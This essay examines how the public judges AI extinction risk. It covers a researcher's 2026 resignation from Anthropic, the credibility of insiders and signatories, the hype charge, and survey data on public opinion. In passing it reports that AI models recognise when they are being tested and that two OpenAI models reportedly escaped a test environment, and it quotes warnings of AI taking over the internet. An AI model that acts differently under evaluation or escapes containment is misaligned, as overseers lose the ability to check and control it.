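Most people will judge the danger of AI by who is worried about it, rather than work through the AI Futures Project's modelling or wait until January 2028 to see whether it was right. Inside the rationalist community, that often means deferring to Yudkowsky. The wider public takes more notice of people who build AI for a living, especially when they quit their jobs.

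### The resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted his claim that "the people building AI" sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade ends. Coxon added that this was not a "marketing stunt", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press told him privately that they were afraid.

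According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the main post had over 115 million views by the next evening. One person can account for several views on X, so the number of people was probably a good deal smaller.

Two senior colleagues backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He also said that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were.

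Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, evidently shared Coxon's alarm about the pace, but not his decision to stop. Within a week he published an essay, apparently inspired partly by Coxon, that asked the industry to "slow down the pace" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). Amodei warned that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators to have almost the same access as employees, and companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Legum called these remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

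Elon Musk, who had called the affair a "psy op", told a podcast on 14 September that when so many people from Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Musk's view would be hard to guess from his interests, because his company SpaceX has an AI subsidiary that competes with Anthropic, but he also stands to gain from Anthropic's growth. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

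Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His reason was that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. The word "admit" presents a forecast as a confession, and people believe confessions because confessing normally hurts the person who does it.

### What Coxon could know

Coxon could testify to what he had seen and heard at work. He told Mills that AI models now recognise when researchers are testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact" of the job. He described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, although he feared it would. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our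 lives*, stressed that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure people were working under, but never called it fake.

Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believe. Hubinger and Marks are well placed to confirm it, but they confirm a little less than it seems. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, while Hubinger's ran to 2036. "The people building AI" also covers many thousands of employees, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune's headline attributes his alarm to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but those years included his time at OpenAI. The companies could find out what their staff believe with an anonymous survey, which would also test what Marks said about seniority.

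Coxon also predicted AI systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. No employee has observed a superintelligence, so when Coxon described what AI will do, he was making an argument from much the same position as any well-informed outsider.

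Insiders have some private evidence. VandeHei and Allen thought it "reckless" to ignore people who see unreleased models, though they conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of the warnings about extinction, but companies release most models within months, and outsiders can then look for whatever alarmed the staff.

In his response on 10 September, Gary Marcus separated the two kinds of claim, defending Coxon personally while rejecting his forecast. Most of the coverage conflated them, and the headlines focused on Hubinger's 10 per cent figure. Hubinger's remark about having no plan was much better evidence, because it concerned his own job, he was among the people best placed to know, and it was unlikely to please his employer.

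### The case against the witness

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears were sincere and that he had real technical ability (Coxon won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad). But Goertzel argued that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company, and that an organised network with a practised media strategy had helped him go public.

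Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source claimed that the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews at the same time. If true, this counts against Coxon's candour but has no bearing on what Hubinger and Marks wrote. Johnston thought that some tabloid articles attacking people who warn about AI looked planted, so each side now accuses the other of covertly arranging press coverage.

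Goertzel's point about Coxon's earlier beliefs matters more than who booked the interviews. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that something alarming is happening inside AI companies. A researcher who joined without any worries might have a 20 per cent chance of quitting in alarm if it is, and a 2 per cent chance if it isn't, so that resignation should raise your estimate to about 53 per cent. A researcher who was already convinced might have a 40 per cent chance of quitting if it is, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't, so your estimate should rise only to about 13 per cent. If Goertzel is right that Coxon was already convinced, the resignation is strong evidence of Coxon's sincerity but only weak evidence that something alarming is happening at Anthropic.

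Journalists also choose which departures to report. If each of a company's 5,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of publicly quitting in alarm this year, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. Readers would learn more from how many people leave for this reason, and whether the number is rising, than from the most dramatic case.

Coxon's exit raised an awkward question about those who stayed. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people who expect dangerous superintelligence within three years will naturally look at the companies still building it and ask whether this is "some kind of death cult". SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", means quitting at once and taking your concerns to the media and governments. Scott Alexander had argued against it, wanting to keep open a plan in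 which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it as late as they can. Buterin, who counts Alexander among his heroes, thought this was effectively the same as a cruder plan to win the race.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that you need a "damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting loudly "obviously works". Coxon's case supports this as far as attracting attention goes. But employees who accept Alexander's plan can fear extinction and still stay in their jobs, so staying isn't good evidence that they are lying about their fears. The plan is very convenient for well-paid people to believe in, which is a reason to examine it closely.

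### What a list of names can show

Other appeals to authority rely on the number of people who sign a statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

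The statement made it unreasonable to claim that no serious researcher worried about extinction. It could do little more, because it gave no probability, date or policy. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 95 could both honestly sign it. The organisers kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could support it.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was more demanding. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements, while the heads of the three companies signed only the earlier one. They had been willing to call the danger a priority, but not to endorse a ban on what they were trying to build.

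The 2025 list also included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Party loyalty can't explain a list with both Bannon and Rice on it, so the list is useful evidence for a politician who wants to know whether a ban could win support from both parties. But someone estimating the chance of extinction can ignore the celebrities. Neither Bannon nor Rice studies AI. They must have got their views of the technology from somebody else, quite possibly from scientists on the same list, and in that case their signatures add almost nothing to what those scientists had already said. The preamble also named worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so we can't tell which of these moved a particular signer.

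The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing know firsthand how fast the work is going, and a slower pace would affect their own projects. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so signing it probably took little courage. The letter was about pace, and someone could want more time without expecting anyone to die.

Lists like these also don't show how many people could have signed. If the companies employ 15,000 people in total, the 1,224 signers whom Mowshowitz counted are 8 per cent of the staff. If only 3,000 employees do relevant research and all the signers are among them, they are 41 per cent of that group. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, or never seen the letter.

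A thousand signatures can represent a tiny minority of a large profession. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, collected over a thousand scientists' names on a statement of doubt about Darwinism. Defenders of evolution responded with a list of scientists who accepted it and were named Steve, or some variant of Steve, and collected more than 1,400 names. For this reason, surveys of AI researchers, despite their faults, are better evidence of what the field thinks than any open letter. Organisers could make open letters better evidence by publishing how many people they approached and asking each signer for a probability and a main reason.

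### Is it marketing?

The rival explanation for these warnings is that they are good for business. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into threats. He was mostly complaining about academics and journalists who, he thought, took claims from press releases and added dystopian consequences. Criti-hype makes the company look powerful and gets the critic attention. This doesn't require a plot between them, and both may be sincere.

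The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), place more of the blame on the companies. According to Scroll.in, they answer "no" to whether AI will take over the world, "they wish" to whether it has come to life, "LOL" to whether it will replace all our jobs and "definitely not" to whether it is about to beat humans at everything. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the guest Nathalie Maréchal said Sanders had bought the story of a superintelligent AI "hook, line, and sinker", and Bender called this "absolutely dreadful".

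Ball was dismayed that reporters showed so little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He describes Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replying only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has come to believe it.

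Alexander tried to rebut the cruder versions of the charge. He argued that independent experts are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". His best evidence is about Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, he discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

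Alexander's evidence about outsiders is weaker. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Most of Alexander's other examples, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, are also former employees. Their former employers no longer control them, but they may still hold ideas they picked up there.

The charge comes in several versions, and they don't stand or fall together.

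The advertising explanation is that companies talk about extinction because it suggests their AI is powerful enough to be good at office work. If so, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reported the opposite. The evidence from 2013 also makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product. Sincere warnings can still help sales. Fortune points out that Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company, and that both it and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Once the shares are trading, anyone can check whether they rise or fall on days when executives issue warnings.

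Some of what critics dismissed as hype has also come true. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bender described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Buterin observes that by November AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis. That substantiates many claims about AI's power, but none about extinction.

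Bender's main complaint is that the companies are distracting the public, "saying 'look over here'" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Warnings about extinction could have this effect even if nobody intends it, since a news programme that spends ten minutes on extinction has ten fewer for everything else. But distraction looks like a poor strategy for the companies. Coxon's warning led Sanders to promise a bill that would stop their main business, which would be far worse for them than bad publicity about water use.

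AI companies might want regulation that keeps out competitors. Rules can do this because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's income. If safety audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more concentrated. Fear could have these effects even if every warning were sincere.

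But political scientists speak of regulatory capture only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public, so a big company's request for a rule isn't enough to show capture. To decide, people have to read the proposals and work out who would bear the cost. Amodei's proposals would put evaluators inside the leading companies, including Anthropic. Legum considers these remedies toothless, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they would crush smaller rivals. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how industries that want no rules can exploit the suspicion of capture by denouncing any proposed rule as an example of it.

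Alexander is therefore right that the conspiracy theories are false or badly supported, but his evidence hardly affects the arguments of Vinsel and Ball, which don't depend on anyone lying. Ball says the industry imposed the story of extinction on the public, but he also traces it to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI products. The industry seems to have adopted and amplified a fear that other people had already worked out.

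### Choosing between experts

In a 2001 paper the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each one argues, who agrees with them, what interests they have and how often they have been right. Five similar tests work well for AI:

- *Relevant expertise* means knowing about the particular thing in dispute, and a brilliant engineer may know little about how governments respond to a crisis.
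- *Track record* means earlier predictions that other people could check.
- *Independence* covers both money and ideas. An expert who learned an opinion from another expert isn't a second source.
- *Agreement among experts* counts for more if they reached their views separately.
- *Cost to the speaker* is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong.

Here is how Coxon, Hinton and Yann LeCun do on them.

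| | Coxon | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | training large models; life inside two companies | how neural networks learn | how neural networks learn |
| Track record | no known public forecasts | right about neural networks, too early about radiologists | right about neural networks, too pessimistic about language models |
| Independence | reportedly worried before he joined; still owns OpenAI shares | left Google in 2023 to speak freely | runs a $3 billion AI company |
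| Agreement | senior colleagues back him on what staff believe | Bengio agrees; most surveyed researchers give lower figures | far below most surveyed researchers |
| Cost | unvested Anthropic shares and a career | a job, near the end of a long career | little that is visible |

Coxon is more credible as a witness than as a forecaster. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. That is persuasive as far as Anthropic is concerned, though he still has a stake in OpenAI. Nothing in his record shows whether he is good at predicting what AI will do by 2030.

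Hinton and LeCun are harder to rank by their credentials. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio for work on the same technology. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, but that was also for work on the technology, not for forecasting its effects. His prizes alone are therefore not a good reason to believe him over LeCun.

Hinton's and LeCun's past predictions don't settle the question either. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better than they could within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. In early 2022 LeCun said that not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.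 The two men erred in opposite directions, but LeCun's mistake is more relevant to the present question because it concerned what this kind of AI can learn.

Hinton also does better on independence and on agreement with other researchers. LeCun has a commercial interest in governments leaving AI alone, although by the standard Alexander applies to Amodei, it would be unfair to assume that this interest explains his opinion. Hinton's published range is two to ten times the 5 per cent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, while LeCun's figure is at most one five-hundredth of that median.

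These tests give a novice some reason to lean towards Hinton, mainly because they make LeCun's extreme confidence look unwarranted. They don't support Hinton's specific numbers, and his comment on *Newsnight* shouldn't count as separately confirming Hubinger's estimate, since he was only asked whether it was reasonable. Hinton and LeCun could make the choice easier by giving probabilities for the same dozen events over the next two years.

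## Does talk of doom change public belief and trust?

Most people who heard the warnings of September 2026 will never compare Hinton's record with LeCun's. Campaigners hope that such warnings make the public take the danger seriously. Some critics fear that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, and others fear that people will stop trusting anyone who warns of danger. Researchers have tested the fear about attention fairly directly, but there is much less evidence about trust.

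### Do people have room for two worries?

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article in reply, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms.

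In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about AI as a threat to humanity change how people judge its risks. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how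 likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, roughly the effect of one reader in four moving up a point and nobody else moving. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady, though it rose by 0.18 in the first study. In the third study, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

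One result points the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing dozens of hypotheses, a few of which would look significant by luck, and the resulting p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study didn't find the same drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, which could easily have been chance. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This is a bit too strong, because Hoes and Gilardi showed only that there was no consistent sign of distraction in people who had just read five headlines.

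Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of one short reading, so nobody knows whether it would last a week or grow over years of news coverage. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect could come from reading anything about AI. On a rating scale, people can also rate every worry highly. Rankings would be a stricter test, since one worry can rise only if another falls. They collected rankings too, but their main analysis uses the ratings.

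Many critics are more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

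The claim that doom talk distracts from present harms by fuelling AI hype is harder to test. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a critic who makes it has to show that hype and investment grew, that talk of extinction caused the growth, and that the growth drew attention away from present harms. The second step looks weakest, because ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction too.

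### Does alarm cost the speaker trust?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show how a warning affects trust in the speaker, because they varied the subject of the headlines and not the speaker or the degree of certainty. None of the 19 outcomes they measured was trust in the people giving the warning. Researchers could easily test this by attributing the same warning to an Anthropic employee, a professor or a protester, and stating it as a certainty, as a 10 per cent chance or as something that "could" happen. They would then ask participants how much they trusted the speaker, and ask again a year later if nothing had happened. The second interview matters most, because a false alarm can reduce trust in the speaker only once people know it was false.

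Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, offers some guidance, though only by analogy. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on such appeals, many of them about health. On average the appeals worked modestly well, and they worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger. The researchers found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired. But people who have just heard about superintelligence have no remedy as direct as giving up smoking, and can do little except write to a politician. By this standard "Death with Dignity" is a particularly poor message for the public, because it presents defeat as almost certain.

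Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that people trusted a figure and its source only slightly less when it came with a numerical range. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. Their experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, which are very different from forecasts of extinction, but the results suggest that someone like Hubinger could say "somewhere between 3 and 40 per cent" without losing much of the audience's trust.

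Trust in AI companies is low. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Gallup had found in May that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Warnings about AI may have contributed to this distrust, but so may layoffs or a general dislike of billionaires. People can also distrust the companies' leaders and still share their fears. They can reasonably doubt an executive's promises to cure disease but believe the same executive's warnings, because only the promises obviously help to sell the product.

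### What the pollsters asked

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

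People can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver from Minnesota whose main worry is driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

Quinnipiac asked about extinction more directly: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In its September poll, 73 per cent were concerned, 38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Evidently, most Americans are uneasy about the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe but don't regard it as the main danger.

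Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. In each, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited".

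Roser used only surveys with random samples and excluded opt-in polls, which let people sign themselves up. One opt-in poll suggested that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3 per cent. People who click through a survey carelessly can add several points to an extreme answer, so there is good reason to be cautious about any opt-in poll on the end of the world.

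Roser treats the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll who were "concerned" as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk. This is probably right if a tiny risk counts, but "concerned" mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may sensibly be very concerned. The share is much lower when pollsters ask about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

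Only 6 per cent of the voters in that poll put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2 per cent thought it likely and included AI. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, hardly more than among voters in general. Some of them may have given the pollster an answer they had barely thought about, and others may believe it but see no point in voting on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

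The longest series on extinction comes from YouGov (2023), which asked people how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with nearly the same wording. The table shows both alongside the two polls from 2026.

| When | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | concern that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
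| November 2023 | the same (YouGov) | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | nearly the same (MarketingProfs) | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct (Jain) | 27% said it was likely |
| September 2026 | concern that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Concern seems to have fallen gradually during 2023 and 2024, although famous scientists were issuing warnings for much of that time. The jump to 73 per cent is partly due to a change of wording, because it's easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that AI "will" end it.

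Journalists often make such results sound stronger than they are. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in one September poll saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) wrote about a Politico poll on the subject under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, though many people who see a moderate risk are presumably not terrified.

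### Before and after September 2026

Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed don't seem to have transformed public opinion, since polls from before and after 8 September are mostly similar. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 per cent in September.

Opinion about the pace of AI looks similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent said "too quickly" in February, one point below AP-NORC's figure for September. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among Pew's respondents who gave one, 75 per cent said "too quickly", so there may have been no rise. A YouGov poll in May found 71 per cent.

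These questions may be too broad to detect a change in fear of extinction specifically. Quinnipiac's survival question would be better for that, but a single reading can't show a trend. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* did report growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings.

American opinion of AI had worsened noticeably before September. In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and the best-known open letters followed within months, so either could explain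 the rise.

Fear about jobs may also have worsened public attitudes to AI. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. People starting their careers have an obvious reason to dislike that prospect, whether or not they have heard predictions of AI doom.

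AI systems had also begun to make the news for misbehaving. Two OpenAI models, for example, had reportedly escaped from a test environment. Such stories probably made people more receptive to Coxon's warning, so it is hard to say how much of any change in opinion the warning caused. A pollster already interviewing people in early September could get a better estimate by comparing responses from the 6th and 7th with those from the 9th and 10th, since the job market hardly changes in three days. But this would still measure the effect of the whole controversy, including Hubinger's posts and the attacks on Coxon.

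### Liberals move, conservatives don't

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the clearest evidence of partisan sorting. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. If the warnings were persuasive in themselves, concern should have risen among conservatives too, unless something else was lowering it.

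Party politics may have changed public belief about AI. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, arguing that this would give China an advantage, and people often adopt the views of politicians they already support on unfamiliar issues. In YouGov (2026), a poll taken in late May and early June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's September figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The gap apparently grew from 5 points to 22, though differences between the pollsters could explain some of the increase. Also in September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

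Other findings suggest that the partisan split is still shallow. Clearer Thinking, which runs studies on reasoning and behaviour, found no significant link between people's politics and their overall worry about AI. Its model, based on a range of personal characteristics, explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Labow likewise reports that similar shares of both parties want AI kept under human control. So far the parties seem to be diverging much more over how alarmed to be than over whether to have safeguards.

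Politicians and investors have been more hostile than voters. The insult "doomer" and the attacks on effective altruists come mostly from people who oppose AI regulation, but the left is suspicious of effective altruists too. A former Biden official told Politico that in Silicon Valley they are seen as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes this remark and reports that Marc Andreessen has called efforts to publicise AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million for the side opposed to regulation.

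Name-calling may not change many minds. Conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, so the insults haven't visibly reduced their concern, though they may have kept it from rising.

### Blunt, careful or broad?

People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about how to talk about it. The case of John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, shows that blunt warnings can win supporters but can also backfire. He knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in Time in which Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a too-powerful AI to kill every human being. Sherman now campaigns on AI risk full-time. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct its public engagement, but parted with him about two weeks later over an inflammatory remark on a podcast.

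Marcus and Pinker think the alarm is harmful in itself. Marcus says it distracts people from what AI is already doing, though Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence of this among ordinary readers. Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that a constant supply of doomsday scenarios makes people fatalistic. Jain's voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher, which could reflect fatalism, but could equally mean they had heard too little about the subject to take it seriously.

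The writer Alex Wennerberg complains instead that carefully hedged warnings go unheard. The coverage of September 2026 only partly supports him. Headlines featured Hubinger's percentage more than his remark about having no plan, but "more than 10 per cent" is also a hedged claim, and it still horrified many people. A hedged warning may be heard if it is short and specific.

Transformer argues that the movement's main problem is that it talks to too few kinds of people. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left for the campaign group Humans First, wants the movement to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. He thinks these problems all stem from a few unaccountable billionaires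 having too much power.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on a test of messages on 1,063 people. They say that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health worked better. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and published ten months before Coxon resigned. A message about jobs may well recruit people who would stop campaigning once their jobs were safe, which is a problem for anyone who fears extinction above all.

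Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he worries that a movement which takes up everybody's concerns could end up dropping extinction from its agenda. He also said a badly run popular campaign might squander the field's two best assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will shape it.

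Polling supports McCoy's case on one point. Campaigners don't need to persuade many more people that AI needs rules, because 86 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Campaigners lack voters who care enough to punish a politician for ignoring the issue, and people who fear for their jobs might become such voters. But Leicht is right that the resulting law might have little to do with superintelligence. A more modest approach would be to campaign with those groups only for measures that serve both sides' aims, such as outside testing, and leave campaigning over data centres to others.

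### Did the warnings help to build the thing they warned about?

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the warnings backfired by drawing talented people and money into building AI. The publication Transformer gives some support for this, reporting that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter, perhaps half teasing, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

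A warning about superintelligence could encourage people to build it. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence is possible, and that whoever builds it may decide the future, has reason to see it as the most important thing in the world to build. If they also trust themselves more than their rivals, the warning gives them a reason to build it first. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, raised this objection in a survey of AI safety experts. If the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people terrified of climate change, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

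Before 2022, OpenAI had no successful product, and its founders were acting on beliefs about the future. Without those beliefs, ChatGPT might not have existed in the form it did. The argument that ChatGPT, rather than any warning, set off the surge of investment leaves out this earlier period.

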